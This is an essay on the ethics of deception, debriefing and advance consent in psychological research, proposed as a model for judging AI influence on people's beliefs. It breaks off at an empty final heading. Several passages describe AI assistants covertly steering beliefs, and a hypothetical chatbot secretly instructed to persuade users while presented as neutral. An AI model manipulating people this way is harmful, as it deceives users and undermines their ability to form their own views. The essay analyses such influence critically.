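# Deception and debriefing in human-subjects research as a model for judging AI influence in hindsight

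## What deceptive research and hindsight endorsement are

Deception in research means deliberately causing participants to believe something false about the study or its content. Psychologists have relied on it for decades, and most industrialized countries allow it under certain conditions. A committee must review the plan beforehand, the risk must be low, and the researchers must normally tell participants the truth when the study is over. Some people who assess AI systems have taken these steps as a model for judging whether a system's influence on someone's beliefs was acceptable. The idea is to tell the person about the influence afterwards and see whether they endorse it.

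### A quiz with false scores

The University of North Carolina (UNC)'s 2025 guidance, *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information*, gives a simple example. Participants take a quiz, and the researchers tell them they did poorly, whatever their real score. Suppose a psychologist wants to use this to find out whether people who have just failed at one task give up sooner on the next.

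Before recruiting anyone, the psychologist needs approval from a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. UNC asks her to explain why the study needs a falsehood, why no honest method would work, how she will limit distress, and how she will tell participants the truth, with the script attached. Kimmel (2011), in *Deception in psychological research*, points out that a researcher who only wants participants in a low mood can have them write about a sad experience of their own instead of lying to them about their intelligence. A study of failure seems harder to do without the lie, so the psychologist also asks for an alteration of consent, which is the committee's permission to leave out or change some of what participants must normally hear before they agree. One legal condition is that the study carries no more than minimal risk, meaning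 risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, though definitions vary between codes.

A student signs up for what is advertised as a study of problem solving. The consent form describes the tasks, the time they take, the $15 payment and his right to stop at any point, but it does not mention false scores. It may include a notice of the kind UNC suggests, such as "Not all study details have been explained." By signing a form with that notice, the student gives advance agreement, meaning that he consents before the study to being misled or kept unaware of something unspecified. UNC does not require such a notice, but researchers who leave it out must justify the omission.

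Suppose a psychologist gives a participant a quiz and, without looking at his answers, tells him that he came in the bottom fifth. She then gives him some hard puzzles and times how long he keeps trying. In the debriefing afterwards, researchers explain to participants what the researchers did, what was false and why. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* uses a separate word, dehoaxing, for convincing participants that they really were deceived. It illustrates the need for dehoaxing with false test scores. A student who believed a bad score may go on believing it after a verbal correction, so the researcher may have to demonstrate the deception. In the quiz study, the psychologist could show the participant the feedback sheet, which she printed before he arrived.

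The last step is data withdrawal, in which participants can remove their data from a study after learning what it was about. In a sample script that Oregon State adapted from the University of California, Berkeley, participants who refuse the use of their data still receive their $15. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who have deceived participants to let them withdraw their data, while UNC lets the committee decide whether to require this. Before the student leaves, the psychologist asks him not to tell his classmates about the study, because the next participant has to believe the score too.

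Researchers can also withhold information about a study, such as its purpose, without saying anything false. This is called incomplete disclosure. In UNC's example, participants take a timed test without knowing that the researchers are studying the effect of background noise. Usage varies: Oregon State counts incomplete disclosure as a type of deception, and Kimmel speaks of active and passive deception. The line between withholding information and giving a false account is not always clear either. Another of UNC's examples of incomplete disclosure looks closer to a cover story. Participants believe a questionnaire is about their memories of growing up, but the researchers chose its statements to provoke an emotional response and are tracking that response.

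### How the rules came about

According to Kimmel, the social psychologist W. Edgar Vinacke objected as early as 1954 to studies that deceived people and sometimes put them through painful or embarrassing experiences, but few colleagues were ready to take up the issue. Deception became notorious with the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale between 1960 and 1964. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to punish another person's wrong answers with increasingly strong electric shocks, and many went on to the end of the scale. The shocks were fake, and the person supposedly receiving them was acting.

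The psychologist Diana Baumrind published the best-known criticism of Milgram's study in 1964. She argued that volunteers come to a laboratory ready to trust the experimenter, that Milgram had used this trust to put them under severe distress, and that the experience could change how they saw themselves and whether they later trusted authorities. Milgram replied partly by citing a follow-up survey in which most former participants said they were glad to have taken part, so the dispute over the most famous deceptive study was already partly about how participants judged it in hindsight.

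Critics also worried that every deception that became known would make later volunteers more suspicious, and that the public might stop trusting psychologists altogether. The criticism did not slow the practice at first. Kimmel mentions a 1968 cognitive dissonance experiment that used 18 deceptions. Estimates of the share of psychological studies that used deception reached nearly 70 percent in 1975.

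Medical research had more influence on the eventual law. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers deceived men with syphilis about their condition, and the public outcry helped bring about federal regulation. The National Research Act of July 1974 created a commission to set out the basic principles of research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and increasing benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens of research.

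Deception is hard to reconcile with respect for persons. The commission wrote that it is disrespectful to withhold information that people need for a considered judgment "when there are no compelling reasons to do so". That exception lets a researcher argue that the knowledge to be gained is a compelling reason, and much of an ethics committee's work on a deceptive study is deciding whether to believe that argument.

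Federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, which governs the research they support, in 1991 and revised it in 2018. It permits an alteration of consent under several conditions. One is that participants receive additional information after the study "whenever appropriate" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), so the rule does not require debriefing in every case. Avi Belizovsky (2026), in *Trump administration plans to ease oversight of research on humans* (a Hebrew-language report), describes an HHS plan to widen the exemptions for some low-risk studies and clarify what counts as undue influence on participants. As of early October 2026, HHS had stated this intention, but there was no full text of the new exemptions. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacks the plan as a favor to the people who run experiments.

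Regulation made experiments like Milgram's very hard to repeat, but it did not end deception. In analyses that Kimmel published in 2001 and 2004, about 40 percent of studies in leading social psychology journals used active deception, most of it as mild as a white lie. The precedent for deception comes from only some disciplines. Experimental economists in effect banned it among themselves, largely because they feared that participants who expect lies stop believing anything the experimenter says.

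### Hindsight endorsement, and three questions about objection

Hindsight endorsement is a person's approval of an influence on them after learning that it happened and how. If the student in the quiz study learns that the score was invented and says that the psychologist did nothing wrong, he endorses the deception in hindsight. If he leaves in a good mood before the debriefing, he has endorsed nothing, because he does not yet know what she did. Leaving his data in the study is weak evidence of endorsement. He may resent the deception but not care about the data, or he may not want to be difficult when the psychologist has just said, in the Berkeley script's wording, that she hopes to analyze as much data as possible.

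People who discuss debriefing often confuse three questions: whether participants would object if they knew about the deception, whether they do object once they know, and what they can then undo. Each question requires different evidence, and the answers become available at different times.

The committee has to forecast before the study whether participants would object. Oregon State uses a similar test, under which deception is generally unacceptable if the committee judges that a participant might have declined to take part had they known the true purpose. Much depends on who makes the forecast, and Kimmel complains that psychology's ethics codes leave the researcher who wants to run a procedure to predict how harmful it will be. A forecast also concerns participants in general, so even if a committee correctly predicts that nineteen students in twenty will not mind a false score, one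 student still will.

Asking participants after the debriefing measures whether they endorse the deception. Their answers can correct a bad forecast, but only for later participants, because the researchers have already deceived the people they are asking. The measurement also depends on the debriefing having worked. A student who still half believes that he came in the bottom fifth may approve of the study because he thinks it taught him something about his abilities, which it did not. Participants who are never debriefed can neither endorse the deception nor object to it. Both universities let a committee waive the debriefing when the truth would do more harm than the deception, and UNC gives the example of a student whom the researchers picked for weight or perceived unattractiveness.

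Remedy concerns what participants can undo. The student can have his puzzle times deleted, but he can't get back the quarter of an hour he spent thinking he was stupid. It takes experiments to find out whether the debriefing removes his false belief about his ability. Participants can also be affected by learning something true. Oregon State warns of "inflicted insight", which is knowledge about oneself that one would rather not have. A volunteer in Milgram's laboratory who learned that the shocks were fake had still learned what he was prepared to do to a stranger, and deleting his data would not have changed that.

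These answers can differ. A committee may be right that hardly anyone will mind a false quiz score, even though a few students go home with a lasting doubt that they never connect with the study. A participant may object strongly to a lie whose effects were gone within minutes. Participants may also object without receiving a remedy, or receive one without having objected.

### Why the precedent interests those who judge AI

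An AI assistant can shift what a person believes without saying how. It may put one consideration first, leave another out, or describe one option slightly more warmly than the rest. Someone who has just read a helpful answer has little reason to wonder how a different one would have affected their opinion. The user is then in roughly the same position as the student between the quiz and the debriefing, but nobody has planned a debriefing for the user.

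It is hard to say in general which of these influences are wrong. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and influence that respects a person's reason can get "ethically complicated". A developer that draws the line alone imposes its own view of how other people should form their beliefs. Asking the people who were influenced seems to avoid this by using their standards instead, and it doesn't require a finished theory of manipulation. It is less certain that their answers reflect their own standards, because an influence strong enough to change a belief may also change how the person judges the influence.

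Some AI developers' published guidelines already use a similar would-they-object test. In the January 2026 text of its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to treat it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence. Claude is then forecasting the reaction to its own influence, and Kimmel objected to researchers being in much the same position. OpenAI addresses the gap between forecast and measurement more directly in its guidelines, the Model Spec. It wants its models to consider how a user might respond after more thought, but not to treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made" (October 2026 revision, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

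## Deciding whether a deceptive study may go ahead

A researcher in the United States who wants to mislead participants can satisfy the federal rules in two ways. She can ask an ethics committee for an alteration of consent, or she can keep the study short and harmless enough to qualify for an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", in which case the committee reviews at most its privacy safeguards. Only the exemption requires participants to agree beforehand to being misled or kept unaware.

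Both routes are in the revised Common Rule, which the Federal Register (2017), the government's official journal, published with the agencies' reasons. HHS explains that amendments in 2018 postponed the general compliance date to January 2019. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) still treated this version as current and made no substantive changes.

### Altering consent

Under section 46.116(f)(3) of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee may approve an alteration of consent only if it finds, and documents, that all five of these conditions hold:

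1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to participants.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the alteration.
3. If the study uses private information or biological samples that identify people, the researchers could not practicably carry it out with the identifying details removed.
4. The alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
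5. Whenever appropriate, participants or their legal representatives will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

To decide whether a study poses minimal risk, the committee has to consider both how likely a harm or discomfort is and how bad it would be. It compares these with the risks of daily life, but the definition does not specify whose daily life. In the study of false quiz scores, the committee could reason that students often get disappointing marks. That reasoning would be weaker if the psychologist recruited students who were close to failing their degree.

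The rule does not define "practicably". *Assessing the Acceptability of Individual Studies that use Deception* (Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2022) quotes the US Agency for International Development's reading, under which inconvenience alone is not enough. There must be a plausible concern that the consent process would damage the conduct of the study or its findings, for example through a substantial delay or extra cost. The quiz study easily meets this standard, because a student who knew his score was invented would not believe he had failed.

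The condition about identifying details applies only if the researchers keep names. If they want to contact participants again after two months, they have to show that they need the names to do so.

The condition about rights is harder to apply, because many people would say that participants have a right not to be lied to, and if so, no committee could ever approve a lie. Committees that do approve deception presumably have a narrower right in mind, such as the right not to end up in a study that one would have refused to join. Under the last condition, the committee decides whether a debriefing is needed.

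None of the five conditions mentions deception, and none concerns the value of the research, which committees weigh under another section of the rule. When a committee alters consent, it must keep the general requirements in paragraph (a) of the same section, including that people receive the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. A complete waiver of consent can remove even this requirement. A committee may therefore approve a study whose participants don't learn beforehand that they are in one, without asking what a reasonable person would want to know. It must ask this, however, when a researcher only misdescribes her purpose.

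### The exemption for benign interventions

The 2017 revision added the exemption, in section 46.104(d)(3). It covers adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection. Researchers may collect data only through spoken or written answers, typed entries or audiovisual recording. They must also protect privacy in one of three ways: by recording nothing that readily identifies participants, by collecting only answers that would do no damage if disclosed, or by submitting their safeguards to a limited review.

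An intervention counts as benign if it is brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The investigator must also have "no reason to think" that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

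If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed in advance. The agencies explained that "deception" here includes withholding the purpose of the research, so the exemption requires advance agreement even when researchers only withhold the purpose.

While the agencies were consulting on the rule, one research university warned that the exemption could let through studies like Milgram's or the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners in a mock jail. The agencies replied that both would "obviously not qualify", because the investigators had reason to think that some participants would find them offensive or embarrassing. That is probably easier to judge now than it was before the studies were run. The agencies also conceded that some cases would be debatable.

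In July 2017, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), tried to settle some of these cases with guidance made up of ten questions and nine examples. HHS publishes the guidance, but it does not have the force of the rule itself.

The advisory committee interprets a brief intervention as one that lasts from a few minutes to a few hours. Researchers may split it into sessions, but these must all take place on a single day. The limit normally applies to the intervention and not to the measurements around it, so a five-hour visit with one hour of computer exercises and four hours of memory tests qualifies. Playing music in nursing home patients' rooms every night for two weeks does not qualify, although the committee considered the music harmless. An intervention can still count as harmless under the exemption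 if it involves boredom, worry about one's performance or the stress of a timed task.

Two of the examples involve deception. In one, researchers want to know how a restaurant's tipping policy affects customers' satisfaction. They ask people who call for a reservation to fill in an anonymous survey after the meal, and tell them that they won't learn some aspects of the research until the end. They then randomly assign customers to a suggested service charge or no suggestion. This study is exempt because both policies are common in restaurants and neither is likely to upset anyone.

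In the other example, college students use a simulated dating app, and a prospective date, who is really a member of the research team, eventually rejects each of them. These students have also agreed to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods. The advisory committee still concluded that this study is not exempt, because the researchers are trying to make people feel rejected, and many students would probably react with shame and humiliation to both the rejection and the debriefing.

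So advance agreement does not make a hurtful study exempt. The researchers could still apply for an alteration of consent and might get it. People are rejected on real dating apps every day, so an ethics committee could find that the study's risk is no greater than that of daily life.

The examples also show how little the advisory committee expected participants to know when they agree. Participants in the dating study are told that goals and methods are being withheld, but not that the suitor does not exist. The false quiz score falls between the two examples. Worry about one's performance is acceptable, but a psychologist who tells a student that he came in the bottom fifth has some reason to expect that this will embarrass him, and she would be wise to go to the ethics committee.

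### The psychologists' code and the Canadian rule

The American Psychological Association (APA) also has a professional code for psychologists. Standard 8.07(a) forbids them to conduct a deceptive study unless they have determined that its significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception, and that no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Standard 8.07(b) forbids them to deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Standard 8.07(c) covers debriefing and data withdrawal.

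*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) quotes this wording from the 2002 code. The conditions stayed in the code through the 2010 and 2017 amendments, as *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) explains. Radford University's guidance from October 2024 still used the same text (Radford University, 2024).

The code is stricter than the five federal conditions in making the value of the study part of the test for deception. It is more lenient about distress. A psychologist who expects her deception to cause moderate distress does not break Standard 8.07(b), but her study may well exceed the minimal risk that the federal conditions allow. The code also lets psychologists decide whether their own deception is justified, so it protects participants less on its own than alongside a committee.

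Canada's rule, Article 3.7A of the Tri-Council Policy Statement, is closer to the American alteration of consent. It appears in the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, which was still on the official website in July 2026. A research ethics board must be satisfied, and must document, that the study meets five conditions: the research involves no more than minimal risk; the alteration is unlikely to adversely affect participants' welfare; it is impossible or impracticable to carry out the research and answer the question properly with prior consent; the researchers have defined the precise nature and extent of the alteration; and any plan for debriefing, with or without data withdrawal, follows the policy's article on debriefing.

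The commentary on the article fills several gaps in the American text. It defines "impracticable" as undue hardship that jeopardizes the conduct of the research, not mere inconvenience. It requires the potential benefits to outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also allows alterations only to the extent necessary, so researchers must use a design with fuller disclosure if it would answer the question.

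The commentary's example is a study of whether people return a wallet that a stranger dropped in the street, which would be useless if they knew a researcher was watching. In Canada, a board could approve this study under Article 3.7A. In the United States, it could not fall under the exemption for benign interventions, because people can't agree in advance to a study they don't know they are in, so it would need a waiver from an ethics committee.

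### Facts that would change someone's decision

The federal conditions and Standard 8.07 limit how much harm a deceptive study may do, but they are less clear about which facts a researcher may hide. A participant may not care what a puzzle is really for, but may care a great deal that the session includes an injection. Hiding the injection would be wrong even if the injection were safe, because the researcher would be tricking him into taking part.

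Psychologists used to have an explicit limit of this kind. An early version of their principles, reproduced in Fresno State's *The Ethical Principles*, required investigators to tell participants everything that might reasonably be expected to influence their willingness to take part, and treated any failure to do so as a reason for additional safeguards. A later version barred deception about "significant aspects" of a study that would affect their willingness to participate. Clarke concluded in *Justifying Deception* that psychologists who followed this rule conscientiously could never conduct some studies, however valuable the results might be.

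Standard 8.07 no longer contains that bar. A little of it remains in the code's standard on informed consent, under which psychologists tell participants about foreseeable factors that may influence their willingness to take part, "such as potential risks, discomfort, or adverse effects". That standard then refers to Standard 8.07, which permits deception. The nearest equivalent in federal law is the requirement to give participants the information a reasonable person would want, which an alteration of consent cannot remove.

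David Wendler and Franklin Miller, two bioethicists who have written a good deal on deception, want to restore the limit. In a 2004 article that Um quotes, they argued that committees should consider a deceptive study only when the researchers do not deceive participants about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, including risks and potential benefits. In a checklist for people who work on review boards, Amy Davis similarly says that researchers should not use deception to get people to cooperate.

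This limit is hard to apply because the fact a researcher most needs to hide is sometimes the one that would make people decline to take part. Um gives the example of someone who signs up for a supposed test of cognitive ability, when the researchers are really measuring how readily she behaves dishonestly. She might well have declined had she known, but if the researchers tell her, she will behave honestly and they will learn nothing about dishonesty. Read strictly, the limit rules out a good deal of research on cheating, prejudice and obedience, but if only risks and benefits count, it permits studies that many of the participants would have refused to join.

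Committees usually ask what a reasonable person would mind. Under a British rule, the test is whether participants are likely to object once they learn the truth. Um thinks neither forecast is enough, because consent belongs to the individual, who may refuse for a bad reason or for none. The fact that most people would not have minded does not justify deceiving an unusually sensitive participant. This seems right as a description of consent, but as a rule for committees it would require researchers to ask each participant about the thing they are hiding.

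### What 55 guidance documents agree on

Other countries and professions have not resolved these questions. Verbeke and colleagues collected 55 guidance documents that mention deceiving participants for methodological reasons. The documents range from international guidelines for medical research to rules for mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers. Two members of the team analyzed the documents independently and compared results at each step.

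Most of the documents accept deception under certain conditions, though some call for avoiding it as far as possible. They broadly agree that the researcher has to justify the deception and that a research ethics committee normally reviews it. They also broadly agree that the benefits should outweigh the risks and that the deception has to achieve something an honest method could not. Verbeke and colleagues divide the assessment into four steps. A reviewer identifies the particular risks and benefits, decides whether the total risk is acceptable and the total benefit sufficient, weighs the risk against the benefit, and compares the result with that of any honest alternative.

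The documents disagree about how much risk a deceptive study may carry. Ten allow up to minimal risk, and seven require less than minimal risk or none at all. Others use vaguer language, for instance that the risk should be low or that researchers should minimize it, and the review puts the APA code in this group. A few documents appear in more than one group, and even those that use the term "minimal risk" define it differently. Some compare a study's risks with those of daily life, and others with those of a routine examination, in one case specifically of a healthy person. The Indian Council of Medical Research classifies all deceptive studies as more than minimal risk, so a committee that combined this classification with the American limit could not approve any of them.

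The documents also differ on which risks the limit covers. The federal conditions limit the risk of the research as a whole, while the Belmont Report, as quoted by the Online Ethics Center, requires only that the undisclosed risks be no more than minimal. If researchers accurately describe a moderately risky procedure to patients and lie only about which of two harmless pills they will receive, the study meets the Belmont requirement but not the federal one. Wendler has defended the Belmont approach, and it seems the better rule if the purpose is to make sure nobody runs a serious risk unknowingly. The federal limit is easier to apply, because a committee does not have to work out which risks the lie conceals.

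The documents offer little guidance on weighing harms against benefits, and none explains how to assess the size or probability of either. They call for research that is "significant", "valuable" or of "exceptional importance" but don't define these terms. They also barely address the possibility that an honest method may be more dangerous than a deceptive one. For example, psychologists who study aggression often use a fake opponent because without deception they would have to start a real fight.

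Verbeke and colleagues link these gaps to earlier reports that committees review deceptive research inconsistently. Two committees could follow the guidance correctly through the same four steps and still reach opposite decisions about the same study. Anyone who borrows the procedure for another purpose would therefore get a fairly well established list of questions, but no comparably established standard for how much risk is acceptable or how much benefit is enough.

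### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Asking participants to agree to deception in advance is an attempt to give them back some of the decision. The Belmont Report contains a weak form of this. The commission wrote that in many cases it is enough to tell people that some features of the research will stay hidden until the end. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, went further and proposed that researchers tell people before they enroll that a study uses deception. He called this "second order consent", and he and Miller later called it "authorized deception".

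Miller and colleagues make their case with studies of the placebo effect. In one experiment, investigators painfully inflated a balloon in the rectums of 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome. They told the women that they were testing four drugs that had proved effective in preliminary studies. The women actually received two forms of a single drug and two placebos. The doctor who carried out the procedure was the one they normally saw in the clinic.

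Nobody can give fully informed consent to a particular lie, because the lie would fail if they knew its content. But people can be told that a study will involve a lie and decide whether to accept that. Researchers who hide even the use of deception take this decision away from participants, some of whom would have declined. A debriefing does not give the decision back, and Miller and colleagues compare it to paying damages for negligence, which may make up for the harm but does not mean that the victim's rights were never infringed.

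They propose a consent form that would tell participants, roughly, that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study because valid results require it, and that they will explain those aspects at the end. Participants would also read that an independent ethics committee has determined that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately. This is much franker than UNC's notice that not all details have been explained, or than the consent form of an amphetamine study that Miller and colleagues criticize, which mentioned that some information "may be inaccurate".

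The assurance about risks also deals with part of the problem of willingness. The participant does not know what the lie is, but if the committee has done its work, he knows it does not hide a serious danger, though it may still hide something else he would have minded.

The main objection to warning participants that they may be deceived is that people who expect a trick will look for it. A patient who suspects that the painkiller is fake may not expect any relief, and a placebo study needs to produce that expectation. At least two experiments have tested whether such warnings change the results.

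David Holmes and David Bennett (1974) told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. There were no shocks. Students who had read beforehand that a few psychology experiments use deception reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing rates were no different. But the warning was weak because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it concerned psychology in general and not the experiment the students were about to take part in.

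Richard Wiener and Patricia Erker (1986) tested something closer to the real proposal. They had 68 psychology undergraduates read transcripts from an actual rape trial and judge who was responsible. Some students received the true verdict and others a false one. For half of the 68, the consent form included the warning "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warning did not affect how the students assigned responsibility.

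Both results are encouraging, but they are weaker than they look. If Wiener and Erker's students were split evenly, with 34 in each group, a simple comparison would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Miller and colleagues note that psychology students often expect deception, so the students who weren't warned may have been suspicious too. Miller and colleagues wanted to see the same comparison with patients recovering from surgery, who have more reason to trust what a doctor tells them.

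Withholding a warning about deception does not prevent suspicion, though. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed the psychological evidence and found that having been deceived makes people suspicious. If a researcher deceives participants without warning and then debriefs them honestly, suspicion may not affect her own data, but the participants may be suspicious in the next study they join.

Advance agreement could also reduce the number of volunteers. In one clinical study, researchers told patients that they were withholding details about its purpose, and this had no substantial effect on enrollment. Miller and colleagues consider the question unsettled, but they argue convincingly that a drop in volunteers would not justify hiding the deception, because people who stay away once they know about it did not want to be deceived.

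Um makes the opposite objection, that a general agreement to be deceived about "certain aspects" is too abstract to count for much, and suggests two ways of making it more specific. Researchers can name the area in which they may mislead people and promise honesty about everything else, just as poker players accept bluffing about the cards but not hiding a card up a sleeve. Or they can give participants a list of possibilities without saying which one is true, for example that a pill is either an active drug or a sugar pill. The list contains no falsehood, so where it works, researchers don't need to deceive anyone.

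### A persuasive chatbot on both routes

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether a chatbot can shift people's opinions without their noticing. She invites 400 adults to spend fifteen minutes discussing with a chatbot whether their city should close its center to cars. The invitation says the study is about how people use chatbots to learn about local issues, and calls the chatbot neutral. She has instructed the chatbot to argue gently for the closure with half of the participants, chosen at random. Participants rate the proposal before and after the conversation, and she doesn't keep their names.

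If she applies for an alteration of consent, the committee will probably find the risk minimal, because people hear one-sided arguments from advertisers and relatives every day. That comparison is less convincing if the chatbot invents accident statistics or if the city is about to vote on the question, so the committee could require that the chatbot make only true claims and that the topic have no upcoming vote.

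She then has to show that the study would not work without the alteration. People who know about the chatbot's instructions would plausibly resist its arguments, but the committee should ask for evidence, because researchers sometimes overestimate how much the truth would change participants' behavior. It should also ask whether she needs everything she has planned. She intends to withhold the study's purpose, which is incomplete disclosure, and to call the chatbot neutral, which is a lie. If the study works without the word "neutral", the Canadian rule would require her to delete it.

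The committee can skip the condition on identifying details unless she wants to contact people again to see whether their change of opinion has lasted. It will certainly want a debriefing. It will have more difficulty deciding whether a reasonable person would want to know, before agreeing, that a machine will try to change their mind about local politics. Many people probably would, and an alteration of consent can't leave out information of that kind. Her best answer would be evidence that people who hear an honest description of the study sign up just as readily.

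The exemption looks easier to meet at first. The participants are adults, the conversation is short, they type their answers and nobody records their names. A dispute about traffic is unlikely to offend them. If she changed the topic to abortion, or had the chatbot feign affection for lonely users, her study would be close to the dating app example. If the conversations continued daily for eight weeks, they would no longer be brief.

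The condition about lasting effects is hard to apply to this study. Persuasion is meant to change what someone thinks, and the researcher may well hope to find that the change lasts. She can promise only that any lasting effect will not be adverse, and a participant who used to like driving into town may consider it adverse.

She also needs participants' advance agreement to qualify for the exemption. If she states on the form that she may mislead them about the chatbot's instructions, most of them will guess the rest. If she mentions only "certain aspects", they will know something is wrong but not what, and some may distrust everything the chatbot tells them.

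She might do better to list the possibilities. She could truthfully tell all 400 participants that the chatbot may be neutral or may have instructions to favor one side. If their opinions still shift, she has shown, without lying, that a chatbot can persuade people who are on their guard. If their opinions do not shift, she has learned that a warning may protect people, but not how far the chatbot would have moved them without one. In that case, she could go back to the committee with a much better argument that she needs the deception.

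## Predicting whether participants would object if told

Under the British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics*, a deception is inappropriate if disclosing it is likely to lead to "discomfort, anger or objections" from participants. Psychologists who follow this rule have to predict, before they deceive participants, how those participants will react to being told. The American Psychological Association's Standard 8.07, which Miller and colleagues reprint, contains no such test.

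### How the British rule changed

The British Psychological Society's earlier principles, which the 2014 edition of its code dates to 1990, ruled out deception if participants were "typically likely to object or show unease once debriefed". If there was any doubt, researchers had to consult someone before the study. The society thought it best to ask people who shared the participants' social and cultural background, because investigators might not know enough about what a study would mean to people of another age, gender or culture. But it allowed that advice from an ethics committee or from experienced, disinterested colleagues "may be sufficient", so researchers could follow the rule without consulting anyone who shared the participants' background.

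By 2010 the British Psychological Society had adopted the present wording and dropped the advice about consultation from its section on deception. The 2010 code keeps some of that idea in its requirements for committees, which should normally include people who reflect the ethnic diversity of the local community and at least one trained outsider. This is a weaker safeguard, because a committee of seven can't include someone from every group that a university's psychologists recruit. The society updated the code in April 2021.

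Some universities apply the rule more strictly than others. The University of St Andrews' *Deception*, a guidance page for applicants, quotes the rule and asks researchers to justify the deception and plan for distress, but it offers no method for predicting how participants will react. Under the University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021), possible "discomfort, anger or objection" makes a study high-risk but does not rule it out, and the researcher must allow 60 days for review. Oxford lists falsely telling participants that they did poorly on a cognitive task as a potentially upsetting deception, so the study of false quiz scores would get the longer review there.

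Neither version of the British rule specifies how many participants have to object. The word "typically" in the old principles suggests that the ordinary participant is the standard. The newer wording omits it, so a literal reader could apply the rule to even one objection. If each of 400 participants independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one will object is 98 percent, so hardly any large study would pass under that reading. Committees presumably still have the ordinary participant in mind.

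### Four standards and one chatbot

A researcher who promises that participants "won't mind" could mean that they would have consented if they had known the truth, that they won't object once they learn it, that they won't even feel uneasy, or that no reasonable person would object. The 1990 principles covered objection and unease. *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a review of guidelines for medical research, lists a version of the consent standard, in which the committee checks that researchers have withheld nothing that would make a reasonable person refuse to take part. Some bioethicists would let researchers omit the debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous and no reasonable person would object to being involved.

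These standards can lead to different judgments of the same study. Suppose the political scientist whose chatbot argues for closing the city center to cars could know how 100 of the people it argues with would react. Forty would have declined to take part if they had known that the chatbot would try to change their minds. After the debriefing, 55 would feel uneasy, mostly because they hadn't noticed the attempt. Only six would object to what she did. Four of them would wrongly believe that bicycle manufacturers paid for the study. The other two own shops in the center and would think nobody should have secretly lobbied them about their own livelihoods.

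| Standard | Among the 100 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Would have consented if informed | 40 would have refused | Probably fails |
| Would object afterwards | 6 object | Passes, if the ordinary participant counts |
| Would feel uneasy | 55 feel uneasy | Fails |
| No reasonable person would object | 2 object with good reason | Fails |

Whether people would have consented beforehand may not predict whether they object when told. Many of the 40 who would have refused simply didn't want to spend fifteen minutes arguing with a machine, and afterwards they don't care. Someone who would gladly have agreed to an honest request may be angry about being lied to.

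The unease standard is the strictest on deceptive research, because most people find it a little unpleasant to learn that they believed something false. The current British rule mentions "discomfort", so as written it is about as strict as the old one. Under the reasonable-person standard, the committee has to decide whose reasons are good. It may get that wrong, but it does have to consider the reasons. In this case the researcher can easily solve the problem by leaving out people who work in the center.

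### Asking the committee, or people like the participants

Nobody knows in advance how 100 participants will react, and the easiest substitute is the committee's own judgment. Its members have no stake in the study and have usually seen many others. But they get little feedback on their forecasts. Oxford requires researchers to report any adverse consequences of a deceptive study, so the committee would hear about a serious upset but not about twenty people who went home annoyed. Members may also differ from participants in age, education and familiarity with research, and a professor who has run experiments for thirty years may have forgotten that a false quiz score can be upsetting.

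The researcher can also run the study on a few pilot participants, debrief them and ask whether they mind having been deceived. This shows how people react when they have actually believed the lie. But the pilot itself deceives people, so someone must first predict whether they will object. A pilot is most useful for stopping a bad study early. If three of the first ten participants in a 400-person study are upset, she can spare the other 390. The British code recommends pilot testing the information and debriefing on at least one naive person whose literacy is at the lower end of the expected range. That can reveal a confusing debriefing, but one person's reaction is little help in predicting how many others will object.

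A consultation panel avoids deceiving anyone. The researcher describes the whole study, including the lie, to people who resemble the participants and asks whether they would take part or would mind. Patry (2001), in *Informed Consent and Deception in Psychological Research*, discusses a version called presumptive consent, which lets the study go ahead if an overwhelming majority of these "mock subjects" would agree to it. Patry rejects this because the study would still wrong the minority who would have refused, and because even a unanimous panel does not prove that every real participant would agree. Clarke objects that panels of peers will miss atypical people, who may suffer in ways their peers do not.

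Patry and Clarke are right that a panel's answer is not the participants' consent, and whether a correct guess about consent has any moral force is a separate question. But to be useful as a forecast, the panel's answer only has to be more accurate than the committee's guess, and it probably is when the committee knows little about the participants.

The main weakness of the panel's forecast is that its members are judging a lie they never believed. They read that a chatbot had instructions to favor one side, but they don't discover that their own opinions moved because of it. They could underestimate how embarrassed participants would feel, or be more indignant on behalf of imaginary participants than real ones would be for themselves.

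### Letting someone else know the truth

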